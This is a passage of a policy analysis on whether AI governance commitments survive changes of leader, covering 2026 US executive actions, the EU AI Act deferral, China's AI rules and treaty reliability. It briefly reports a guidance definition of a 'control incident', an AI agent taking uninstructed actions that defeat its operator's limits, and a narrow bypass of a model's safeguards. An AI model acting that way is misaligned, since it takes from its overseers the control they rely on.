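Many headlines said the Trump administration had mandated AI incident reporting, but the reporting policy has no legal form. The task force described reporting as a national security obligation and named no penalty for companies that fail to report (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, citing Bloomberg). It asked Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to design a reporting process, and gave itself until about mid-February 2027 to settle the government's approach. The next day the NSA, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

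Even so, it was a marked change, because ten months earlier the same administration had formally withdrawn Biden's draft reporting rule. That rule would have required regular reports, though, while the October demand applies only after something has gone wrong. The new guidance carefully defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions nobody instructed and so defeating its operator's limits, even if no outsider is harmed. It also covers near-misses.

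Companies have reasons to say as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A press statement can't protect companies that report early, as a statute could. The main pressure on them is probably the memory of what happened in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

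### Britain's testers, shut out and let back in

Britain's AI Security Institute had long tested American models before release, and it helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from it. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies".

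On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times ran the news from Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters received no immediate reply from the White House or the companies. Both the request and its withdrawal are known only from press reports, so companies had no document in which to check the current position. The British government had no say in either decision, although its institute's work depended on both.

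| Date in 2026 | Step | Form | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Voluntary testing framework | Executive order | In force, but details unpublished |
| 12 June | Licence needed for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Letter to one company | Eased on 26 June, lifted on 30 June |
| Late September | Request to withhold unreleased models from British testers | Request to companies | Dropped by 11 October |
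| 9 October | Demand for incident reports | Press statement | Voluntary guidance a week later |
| 3 December | Dates for hiring auditors and setting controls | Company pledges | First deadline 31 December |

The December step added detail to the September accord. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

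### What drove the changes

New capabilities best explain the timing. Trump rejected a review in May and accepted a shorter one in June, after officials had seen what Mythos could do. The models had changed more than the president's general views on regulation had, and the June order still criticises "overly burdensome regulation" in its first paragraph. This is drift with the usual result reversed, since the government tightened a permissive policy that technology had outgrown.

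Capabilities do not explain why the first controls applied to one company over one reported weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the evidence as a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. PBS News reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with White House officials that Friday. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said that Commerce had evaluated the risks itself.

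Another possible explanation is the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for assurances that the military would not use the company's models to spy on Americans at home or to run weapons without human oversight. Hegseth refused, and the Pentagon banned the company as a "supply chain risk". In comments collected in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company.

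Other events suggest that the quarrel was not the main cause. Six weeks before the letter, the White House was moving towards welcoming Anthropic back because its models were too powerful to ignore, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June the administration also pressed OpenAI to restrict a new model, although OpenAI had no feud with it and OpenAI's president was a major donor to a pro-Trump fund. The quarrel may help explain why officials treated Anthropic so abruptly, but it can't explain why they tightened control over the whole industry.

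The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos while the rest of the Defense Department removed the company's products. NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would struggle to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to strip Anthropic software from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could disregard the order for now. The Pentagon called the pause temporary and insisted that the ban was absolute.

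Broad executive discretion let each of these pressures become policy quickly. Kessler told the committee that a letter of the kind Anthropic received does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The administration had chosen a procedure with only one veto player. This discretion explains why a change of mind could take effect the same evening, though not what officials wanted. It also let them lift the controls in under three weeks, which was good if the June decision was a mistake.

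### Why companies began asking for rules

Many AI executives and investors had backed Trump expecting light regulation. By late June, executives at leading AI companies were telling Politico that his case-by-case controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*).

The length of the interruption doesn't explain this, since Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks and the voluntary review can last 30 days. A review before release delays a product that customers have not yet built anything on, and the company knows roughly when the review will end. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people with no warning and no stated criteria for restoring it. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process in place of one-off licences.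 Thierer, who generally opposes regulation, also disliked the government's discretion, because it could do the most harm to companies out of political favour.

Companies had relied on a hands-off policy that one person could end. A statute might have imposed duties on them but also protected them from sudden controls. Anthropic said in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear process set by statute.

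Much of this evidence comes from anonymous executives in a single Politico report, so it needs some caution. Companies that ask for "a formal process" may also want a weak one. But companies may be more worried than they admit in public. One adviser quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) said they were "walking on eggshells" for fear of further controls. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the administration was improvising because it had dismissed the risks and so had hired few experts to assess them.

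Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The reviews exempt models whose weights anyone can download. One executive thought this exemption made no sense because those models can be just as dangerous. A second Just Security article argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed general licensing by order without a statute. If that is right, companies that want fixed rules will need Congress to pass them.

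### Europe's slower reversal

The EU's deferral, described earlier, changed a law that remains in force. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, must now comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally required. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and needed the agreement of the Parliament and the national governments, which took about seven months. Companies could follow the debate and prepare for the published dates, which Anthropic could not do on 12 June.

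Supporters of the delay argued mainly that the system was not ready. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards on how to comply, and several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a small company would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant, pay for advice and perhaps redo the work. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. The final law uses fixed dates, so slow work on the standards cannot postpone the duties again without a vote.

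Civil society groups answered that people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system would go without protection for longer. Their case is stronger than the sixteen months suggest, because the act covers most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin only if their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore leaves more systems permanently exempt. A delay also favours companies that did not prepare over those that did. If missing standards justify one postponement, they could justify another.

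The readiness problem was real, and enforcing rules that nobody could interpret would have achieved little. But lawmakers could have imposed a duty on systems sold during the delay, and instead they left those systems exempt. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, had already begun to apply in August 2025. The deferral therefore weakened protection against everyday harms far more than it weakened the EU's oversight of the most capable models.

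This was a reversal without turnover under the definition used here, because the centre-right European People's Party remained the largest group after the European elections of June 2024 and von der Leyen won a second term. The outgoing Parliament had approved the act that March, so a definition that treats the elections themselves as turnover would classify the case differently.

The balance inside the Parliament did change, however. Greens and liberals lost seats and parties to the right of the People's Party gained them, which gave the centre-right more possible allies for loosening regulation. The national governments in the Council also change at different times, as Germany's did after its 2025 election. Because the EU never replaces its whole government at once, "partial turnover" is a fairer description than either yes or no. The elections probably made a delay easier to pass, but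 they did not make the standards late, and von der Leyen had commissioned a major report on European competitiveness in 2023, before the elections.

### Personalised rule in elected governments

Some political scientists would look to the governing party to explain Washington's reversals. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright studied elected leaders around the world. They call a party personalist if it exists mainly to advance its leader's career. They measured this using facts from before each leader took office, such as whether the leader had founded the party and what posts they had held in it, so that the leader's later actions would not affect the measure.

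Researchers have found that democracies were more likely to erode when the ruling party was more personalist. In an established party, ministers and legislators have careers that do not depend on the current leader, so they can refuse a harmful demand. In a personalist party, most of them owe their position to the leader and lose it if the leader falls. These governments can still lose elections, unlike the personalist autocracies discussed in the next section, but between elections few people inside the government will defend a commitment that the leader no longer wants to keep.

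Parts of the American record fit this account. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. Trump allowed the sales again that July after meeting Nvidia's chief executive in the Oval Office. The New York Times analysis concluded that whim and influence had shaped AI decisions more than any stated principles. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

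There are also substantial reasons not to apply the research to the United States. Trump did not found the Republican Party, which is more than 160 years old, and many of its politicians built careers before him. The constitution bars him from a third term. Courts can hear challenges such as the customer's lawsuit, and states keep their own AI laws. In November 2026 voters gave both chambers of Congress to the opposition. The research also measures damage to democracy, and a government can change its policies often without damaging democracy.

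The most direct objection to personal rule as the explanation is that Congress gave the executive broad export powers in 2018, and the Biden administration used the same kind of letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. The government also did not act as if one person controlled it when the NSA kept using a model that the Pentagon had banned. Rivalry between agencies could explain the contradictions as well as personal rule does, although aides competing for one leader's favour would produce much the same pattern.

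The reversals should become rarer after Trump leaves office in January 2029 if they came from his hold over his party. If they instead came from powers that Congress delegated and has not narrowed, his successor will also be able to close or reopen access to a model by letter.

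## Commitments under personalist and party rule

Entrenched rulers, who have no scheduled successor, differ in how much they gain by keeping a promise and in who around them can object if they break it.

### Why a ruler might keep a promise

A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades expects to still be in charge when a broken promise does its damage. Suppose dropping a safety rule would gain a ruler 10 units this year, because companies could release products sooner, and lose 1 unit in every later year, because foreign partners would trust the country less. A ruler who expects to be gone in five years would lose about 5 units to gain 10, and so benefits from dropping the rule. One who expects another 20 years would lose 20 units, and so keeps it. An elected government with four years left faces much the same choice as the ruler with five years left, unless its party cares about its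 reputation after the next election.

Economists have argued that some dictators protect property because they expect to rule for a long time. A ruler who can tax a factory for 30 years has little reason to seize it today. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) note a further reason, proposed by Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson, which is that a ruling class with its own businesses also needs secure property. A ruling family that owned AI companies might likewise want stable rules, though not necessarily strict ones.

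The evidence on whether long rule makes property more secure is mixed. Polishchuk and Syunyaev cite one study in which countries that rarely changed governments had less secure property rights, and another in which longer-serving autocrats had better institutions. Growth figures give some evidence against relying on long tenure, but it is indirect, because a ruler can keep promises and still run an economy badly. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared democracies with personalist and other autocracies, using eight sets of GDP figures and six measures of personalism. Wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall came mainly from the personalist ones, whose rulers tend to stay longer.

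A ruler also has to feel secure in office to think decades ahead. Goemans calculated in *Putin's Peers* that coups removed 40 percent of the personalist dictators who lost office, and that these dictators were four times as likely as single-party leaders to fall this way. Rulers who survive the early years are much safer. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that, among post-Cold War autocrats who had been in power for 20 years or more, only 10 percent lost power in coups. The highly personalist rulers in this group who were at least 65 averaged 36 years in power. The time-horizon argument therefore fits a ruler who has already outlasted early rivals. It weakens again if that ruler falls seriously ill, because supporters start looking for the next patron.

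### Who can hold a ruler to it

If the ruler's interests change, perhaps because a rival country pulls ahead in AI, the safety rule's survival depends on whether anyone inside the regime can insist on it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure this with eight yes-or-no questions about each dictatorship in each year. *Personalist Property* (2023), a working paper on seizures of foreign investment, lists them in full. Three concern the ruling party: whether the leader created it, whether the leader controls appointments to its executive committee, and whether that committee merely approves the leader's decisions. The others ask whether high office depends on personal loyalty, and how far the leader controls the security services and the army. A statistical model combines the answers into one score for how personalist the regime is.

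In the Soviet Union, a working party committee could remove a leader. Its top members forced out Georgy Malenkov in 1955. Rivals failed to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, but insiders succeeded in 1964. People who can dismiss a leader can also insist on policies they care about, but they protect only those policies. A committee that worries more about growth than about AI risk could push a cautious leader towards looser rules.

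*Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, by Wilson and Wright, uses data on government takeovers of oil companies. Having a legislature was associated with a lower risk of nationalisation in non-personalist dictatorships but a higher risk in personalist ones. This is a correlation, and rulers choose whether to have a legislature. Still, it is a reason not to treat an AI law as secure just because an assembly passed it.

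Written rules about who holds power can fail in the same way. In 2020 Russia, which Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe as a highly personalised regime, changed its constitution so that President Vladimir Putin could stay in office past his term limit, until 2036. They also cite Kristin McKie's finding that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit, and that about half of those failed. When Turkmenistan's dictator Saparmurat Niyazov died in 2006, the constitution named the speaker of parliament as his successor, but prosecutors opened a criminal case against the speaker and a deputy prime minister took over.

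An independent AI regulator would need protection that personalist and party regimes rarely offer. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that independent regulation is not even an aspiration in China, because powerful state bodies and the businesses they support do not want anyone to monitor or criticise them. Geddes wrote in 1999 that a very high proportion of personalist leaders who negotiated under pressure from lenders or protesters later broke the deal (quoted in Dmytryshyn 2026, *Determinants of Peace Compliance in Personalist Authoritarian Regimes*).

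### When the ruler dies

Most regimes survive the death of a long-serving ruler, even though it looks like the most dangerous moment for a commitment. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) concluded that a death in office rarely opens the way to regime change. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. The people around a ruler who dies in office have usually chosen to support that ruler until then, and infighting would put their own privileges at risk.

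*Personalist Property* cites findings that single-party regimes survived a leader's death in 96 percent of cases, monarchies in 95 percent and personalist regimes in 78 percent. Guinea's regime was one of those that collapsed. When its ruler, Sékou Touré, died in 1984, army officers seized power before the regime had settled on a successor. They disbanded the ruling party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. In Saudi Arabia, the royal family passed effective power to the crown prince after King Fahd's stroke in 1995, ten years before the king died. Power there has since become more concentrated, especially after King Salman made his own son crown prince in 2017, so the average for monarchies may now overstate the Saudi regime's chance of surviving a king's death.

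These figures are consistent with the earlier finding that personalist regimes usually end with their rulers. Many personalist rulers lose power through coups and revolts, which tend to bring down the regime too, whereas a natural death leaves the ruler's supporters in their posts.

A regime can survive while its policies change completely. Four weeks after Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's new leaders imprisoned the Gang of Four, a powerful group of hardliners. Power then gradually moved to a coalition that reformed the economy. The Communist Party's basic rules stayed the same, so researchers record no change of regime. The 96 percent figure for single-party regimes therefore overstates how often a particular policy survives.

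Outsiders also find it hard to learn what a successor will want, because most autocrats avoid naming one, since an heir can gather supporters and push the ruler out early. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept control of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, Tokayev forced him off the council and arrested several of his allies. Where no heir is named, a company or foreign government may have nobody to ask whether a safety rule will outlast the ruler.

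### Seizures of foreign investment

*Personalist Property* follows the promise not to take foreign investors' property through these changes of leader. It records whether each autocracy seized any foreign-owned business in each year from 1950 to 2010, counting only cases severe enough to force the owner out.

They studied 86 leaders' exits from power caused by illness or accident, because the timing of a cancer or a stroke has little to do with politics. Comparing the years before and after any change of leader could mislead, since an economic crisis can both topple a ruler and tempt the next one to seize assets. They took this approach from Jones and Olken (2004), whose *Do Leaders Matter?* found that leaders' deaths were followed by changes in economic growth mainly in autocracies. The 86 include some rulers who lost power shortly before dying of a long illness, such as Mobutu Sese Seko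 of Zaire, because supporters often desert a ruler they know to be dying.

While rulers were in power, personalism made no clear difference to the risk of seizure. A one-standard-deviation increase in the personalism score changed the yearly probability of a seizure by less than 2 percentage points in either direction, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that two effects may cancel out. Personalist leaders answer to fewer groups that would suffer if foreign investors left, so they can seize property more freely. But they also personally collect more of the income from investment and expect to collect it for longer.

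Autocracies seized foreign property in about 6 percent of ordinary years. In the two years after a ruler left, each standard deviation of personalism in that ruler added between 10.8 and 15.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a seizure. The chance would therefore be about 17 to 22 percent after a ruler one standard deviation more personalist than average. The researchers found no significant increase after a ruler of below-average personalism.

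One reason is that a new ruler without working institutions has to reward supporters immediately, because they have no reason to trust promises about the future. Laurent Kabila, who overthrew Mobutu in 1997, seized the country's only rail operator and later sold a three-year monopoly on diamond exports for $20 million to help pay for a war. Another reason is that a new ruler changes who is protected. After Azerbaijan's Heydar Aliyev died in 2003 and his son succeeded him, the government arrested the economy minister and the minister's brother, who co-owned an aluminium venture with a foreign company, Fondel. Fondel lost its stake as well.

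The estimate is less secure than its size suggests. Overall, seizures occurred in about 6 percent of the years after an exit, about the same rate as in other years. Only about ten of the 170 years after an exit included a seizure, so the result depends heavily on where those ten occurred. With a different measure of personalism, which scores monarchies as highly personalist, the main effect was no longer statistically significant, although a simpler comparison of more and less personalist rulers still showed an effect. Filling in missing data with estimates reduced the effect to about 7 points.

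AI safety rules also differ from promises to investors. A new ruler who seizes a railway gains something valuable to hand out. Repealing a testing rule brings in no money, although exempting a friend's company from it could serve the same purpose. Foreign investors can sue or stop investing when a ruler breaks a promise to them, but the public that a safety rule protects can do neither. Personalists may therefore be readier to drop such a rule while still in power than to seize a factory. The data also leave out gradual regulatory changes, which is probably how a safety rule would weaken.

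### A comparison over 12 years

An example with invented numbers illustrates the balance between a long time horizon and the freedom to change policy. In this example, two countries, one of them a democracy, adopt the same AI testing rule. The democracy has a 15 percent chance of reversing the rule in each four-year term. This could be because opponents have a 50 percent chance of winning the election and, if they win, a 30 percent chance of undoing the rule. The rule's chance of surviving three terms is then 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 percent.

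In the other country, a personalist ruler has a 2.8 percent chance of leaving power each year, or about one exit every 36 years. If every successor dropped the safety commitment and succession were the only risk, 71 percent of such commitments would survive 12 years, more than in the democracy. But the ruler may also change their mind while in power.

| Case | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
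|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, 15% risk per term | 85% | 72% | 61% |
| Personalist, 5% yearly chance of a change of mind | 73% | 53% | 38% |
| Personalist, 1% yearly chance of a change of mind | 86% | 74% | 63% |

The personalist's rule is more likely to survive than the democracy's only if the yearly chance that the personalist changes his or her mind is below about 1.2 percent. If only half of successors dropped the rule, that threshold would be about 2.6 percent.

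Nobody has a good estimate of this chance. A ruler who quietly stops enforcing a rule may leave no public record, and researchers have no full list of promises from which to count the broken ones. The 6 percent figure for seizures can't be used as an estimate because it is the chance that a country takes at least one of possibly many foreign businesses in a year, and the chance for any single business is lower.

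The ruler's age also affects how long a promise is likely to last. The 36-year average comes from rulers who had already served at least 20 years, so a ruler at the 20-year mark could expect about 16 more, which implies a yearly exit risk of around 6 percent. If every successor broke the previous ruler's safety rules, fewer than half of the rules would survive 12 years at that rate, even if no ruler changed their mind.

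### China's binding rules and its missing law

China is the most important test of how long AI regulations last under entrenched rule. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and on deepfakes, in force from January 2023. The rules gave users the right to turn off personalised recommendations and required companies to label AI-generated media.

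In April 2023 the regulator proposed rules requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was impossible in practice. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and companies such as Baidu quietly lobbied. The final version, published that July, adopted many of the suggestions. Rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, were also softened in 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that the final version, which took effect on 15 July, narrowed several provisions but strengthened protection for children.

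China's algorithm and deepfake rules were still in force in February 2026, according to the lawyer Kevin Duan in *China AI Note*. The algorithm rules had been in effect for about four years and the deepfake rules for about three, which, as with South Korea's act, is too short a time to show that they will last.

Policy has changed direction several times under the same leader. Singer and Sheehan describe a permissive period from 2017, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020, a looser approach after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and a new phase after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025. They argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind or the economy is weak. These shifts affected how strict new rules were more than they affected existing rules.

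China still has no general AI law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted in May 2025 that the law had not moved up the government's list of priorities. In 2026, officials repeatedly promised faster progress:

| Date in 2026 | Promise |
|---|---|
| March | The justice minister says work on AI legislation will speed up this year |
| 11 May | The State Council's work plan calls for faster progress on a comprehensive law; the legislature's plan lists it only for research and drafting |
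| 31 July | The state planning agency promises to speed up the AI law |
| 3 November | The same agency promises faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system |

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports the November promise, and IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports the July one. In August, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reported that the authorities had not published an official draft. Four promises in eight months show that officials want people to expect a law, but none of the promises includes a date for it.

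The delay is partly deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences explained in an interview (李, 2026, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*) that China prefers to write narrow rules for urgent problems first and a unified law once officials understand the technology better. Narrow rules can be corrected quickly, but they are also easier to loosen, since an agency can rewrite its own rules. Zhi recommended moving safety assessments and algorithm registration into higher-level law, which would give them more authority.

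A general AI law could make promotion of the industry more permanent along with any safeguards. Zhi also wanted the law to put innovation and development first, and its title in the government's plans refers to the "healthy development" of AI.

### How personal is Xi's rule?

How long China's rules last may depend on whether the country is still a party-based regime or has become a personalist one. There are signs of personal rule under Xi Jinping, who has led the Communist Party since 2012. The legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 without an obvious heir. But he did not create the party, which dates from 1921, and its organisation reaches into every ministry and province. Several of the eight questions researchers use to judge whether a regime is personalist, such as whether the top committee merely approves the leader's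 decisions, are hard to answer from outside.

The record on AI gives some support to the view that China is still party-based. Ministries have competed for control of AI policy, and the regulator gave way to scholars and companies on the 2023 draft. The missing law is only weak evidence for this view, since it probably means either that ministries that disagree can still hold it up or that Xi has not made it a priority. However, officials in personalist regimes also bargain over details when the leader does not care much about the outcome.

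Other evidence suggests that decisions from the top can be sudden and large. During the crackdown, the government halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market launch at the last minute and destroyed most of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes a pattern in which the state tolerates a new industry until its problems become politically important, then intervenes sharply. In July 2026 Xi attended China's main AI conference for the first time, according to AI Safety in China. Closer attention from the top could speed up an AI law or quickly change its content.

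Xi is 73, and the next succession matters on both views. On the figures above, the regime would very likely survive it either way. A successor chosen by the party's usual bodies might keep most of Xi's AI rules because officials across the system helped write them. A successor who had to build a new group of supporters might reward some of them with exemptions. Even a party that chose its leader smoothly could change direction, as China did after Mao.

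### Rules on content and rules on safety

Most of China's binding AI rules control what AI systems show people. The 2022 rules directed companies to promote "positive energy" and socialist values, and the deepfake rules were partly meant to protect official information from convincing fakes. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that regulators still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content. Catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control received less attention, and the leading Chinese AI companies generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

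Content rules are likely to last under any Communist Party leader because they protect the party's hold on power. A successor might change which subjects are sensitive but would still want the system that filters them. When the regulator softened its 2023 draft rules to help Chinese companies catch up, it kept the requirement that AI output follow the party's political line. No group inside the regime has a similar stake in rules against dangerous capabilities, so their survival depends on whether leaders continue to see the danger as serious.

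China handles those dangers mostly through guidance and technical standards, which companies can ignore more easily than binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the regulator held back from new binding law after the generative AI rules and worked through a standards committee, TC260, which updates a safety framework every year. In September 2025 the committee published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, but AI Safety in China notes that it creates no new duties for developers. The LessWrong essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that China has no binding rules on advanced AI as strong as California's SB 53.

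Safety has been rising on the agenda. In spring 2026 a working group on advanced AI risks held its first meeting, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and TC260 listed AI agents and safety guardrails among its priorities. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly setting up a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen's ministry mainly handles espionage and political security, so the system might guard more against foreign influence than against accidents.

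A standards committee can respond quickly to new risks and technology, but its standards are mostly voluntary, so the leadership can let them lapse without repealing anything. If the promised law made safety testing a legal duty, the leadership would at least have to abandon it visibly. Outsiders could then see when China had reversed a safety commitment, which they often can't do now.

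## International promises and changes of leader

Governments also make AI promises to one another, and no court can force a powerful state to keep one. If the United States and China agreed to stop training some dangerous kind of model, each would have to judge whether the other's current and future leaders had reasons to comply. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly through military alliances and international organisations. The record of international promises about AI is short and begins in 2023.

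### Why another government might believe a promise

A leader who breaks a public promise may be punished at home, and scholars call the expected punishment an audience cost. The political scientist James Fearon used this idea in 1994 to explain threats in military crises. A president who publicly threatens to defend a neighbour and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, and voters may choose someone else. An opponent who knows this has more reason to believe the threat.

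A ruling party's top committee can make an autocrat's international promises credible if its members can plot without the leader's police finding out, and if foreign governments can see that the committee has the power to punish the leader. Scholars long assumed that democracies had an advantage in making such promises, because voters can remove a leader at little risk to themselves. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept their posts after they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, so they too lost little by acting against their leader. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983. In North Korea, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and outsiders had no reason to think that anyone could hold him to his word.

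Military disputes from 1946 to 1999 fit this account. A state that expects its challenger to back down has more reason to answer a threat with military action. Adjusted for military power, shared borders and alliances, the estimated chance of such a response was about 27 percent when the challenger was a stable democracy or a single-party regime. It was 48 percent for personalist regimes and 44 percent for new democracies, where outsiders had not yet seen the rules tested.

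Those figures concern threats, which differ from promises in ways that matter for AI. A leader who makes a threat is usually still in office when the crisis ends, and everyone can see whether the troops moved. A government might have to keep a promise about AI for decades, and could break it inside a data centre that no foreigners enter.

Ratifying a treaty can show other states that a promise has support beyond the leader who made it. Signing usually shows only that the current government intends to join, while ratification makes the treaty binding and often requires a vote. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which almost always means votes from both parties, so a successor may inherit a treaty that their own party voted for. Ratification is weaker evidence that a treaty will be hard to leave, because a country that needs many people's consent to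 join may still let one person withdraw.

Foreign governments can also punish the leader who cheated rather than the country. McGillivray and Smith (2005), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, modelled this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two states both gain by cooperating, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. In their version, leaders choose how much to cooperate and see each other's conduct imperfectly. When foreign governments catch a leader cheating, they refuse all cooperation until that leader leaves office.

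Suppose cooperation with other states is worth 10 to a country's citizens, and if their leader breaks an agreement, they lose it until they replace that leader. In a democracy, they would lose only 3 by replacing the leader, so they do it. In a dictatorship, they would lose 40 in the uprising needed to remove the leader, so they put up with the loss of cooperation. A democratic leader knows this in advance and has more to fear from cheating, so other states can trust that leader with a deeper agreement. In this model, leaders who are easier to replace are more reliable, and a newly elected leader starts with a clean record abroad.

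Foreign governments can punish a leader who breaks an agreement by withholding cooperation until that leader leaves office. With an elected leader, this depends on voters wanting the agreement. If they elected someone who had promised to leave it, they would not value the cooperation being withheld. Imperfect information is also a bigger problem for AI agreements than for trade agreements, because a government that cannot see inside another's laboratories will miss some cheating and sometimes punish a leader who complied. Dictators can be punished for cheating for as long as they rule, which may be 30 years. But this deters only those who want the benefits of cooperation.

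### Alliances and treaties under different regimes

Military alliances are a good test of these ideas because they are written promises, and wars show whether states keep them. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honoured their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break them, as were states whose power or way of making policy had changed since they signed. Leeds argues that major powers lose less by breaking their word, which is discouraging for AI because the United States and China matter most.

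The 75 percent figure may understate how reliable alliances were. An alliance that everybody expects to hold can deter the attack that would have tested it, so wars may have more often tested alliances that people doubted.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether countries were more likely to end bilateral alliances before the scheduled date when a new leader had a different supporting coalition from their predecessor's. In data from 1919 to 2001, such a change made early termination more likely in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

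The alliance study by Leeds and colleagues is the most direct evidence that electoral turnover need not break international promises, but it does not show why. Democratic institutions may restrain new leaders, as they conclude. Another possible reason is that democracies sign alliances mainly when their large parties already agree about the enemy, so a new government has no wish to leave. If that agreement explains the result, the study gives little reason to expect AI rules to last when the parties disagree about them.

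Other work disputes that autocracies as a group are less reliable. *Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) compared how readily different types of authoritarian regime signed international treaties and complied with them. Most types differed little, if at all, from democracies. The exception was "bossism", a party-based regime that one person dominates. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. All governments, including democracies, were more willing to sign with a boss than with a democracy and less likely to comply afterwards, perhaps because they expected little from the other side.

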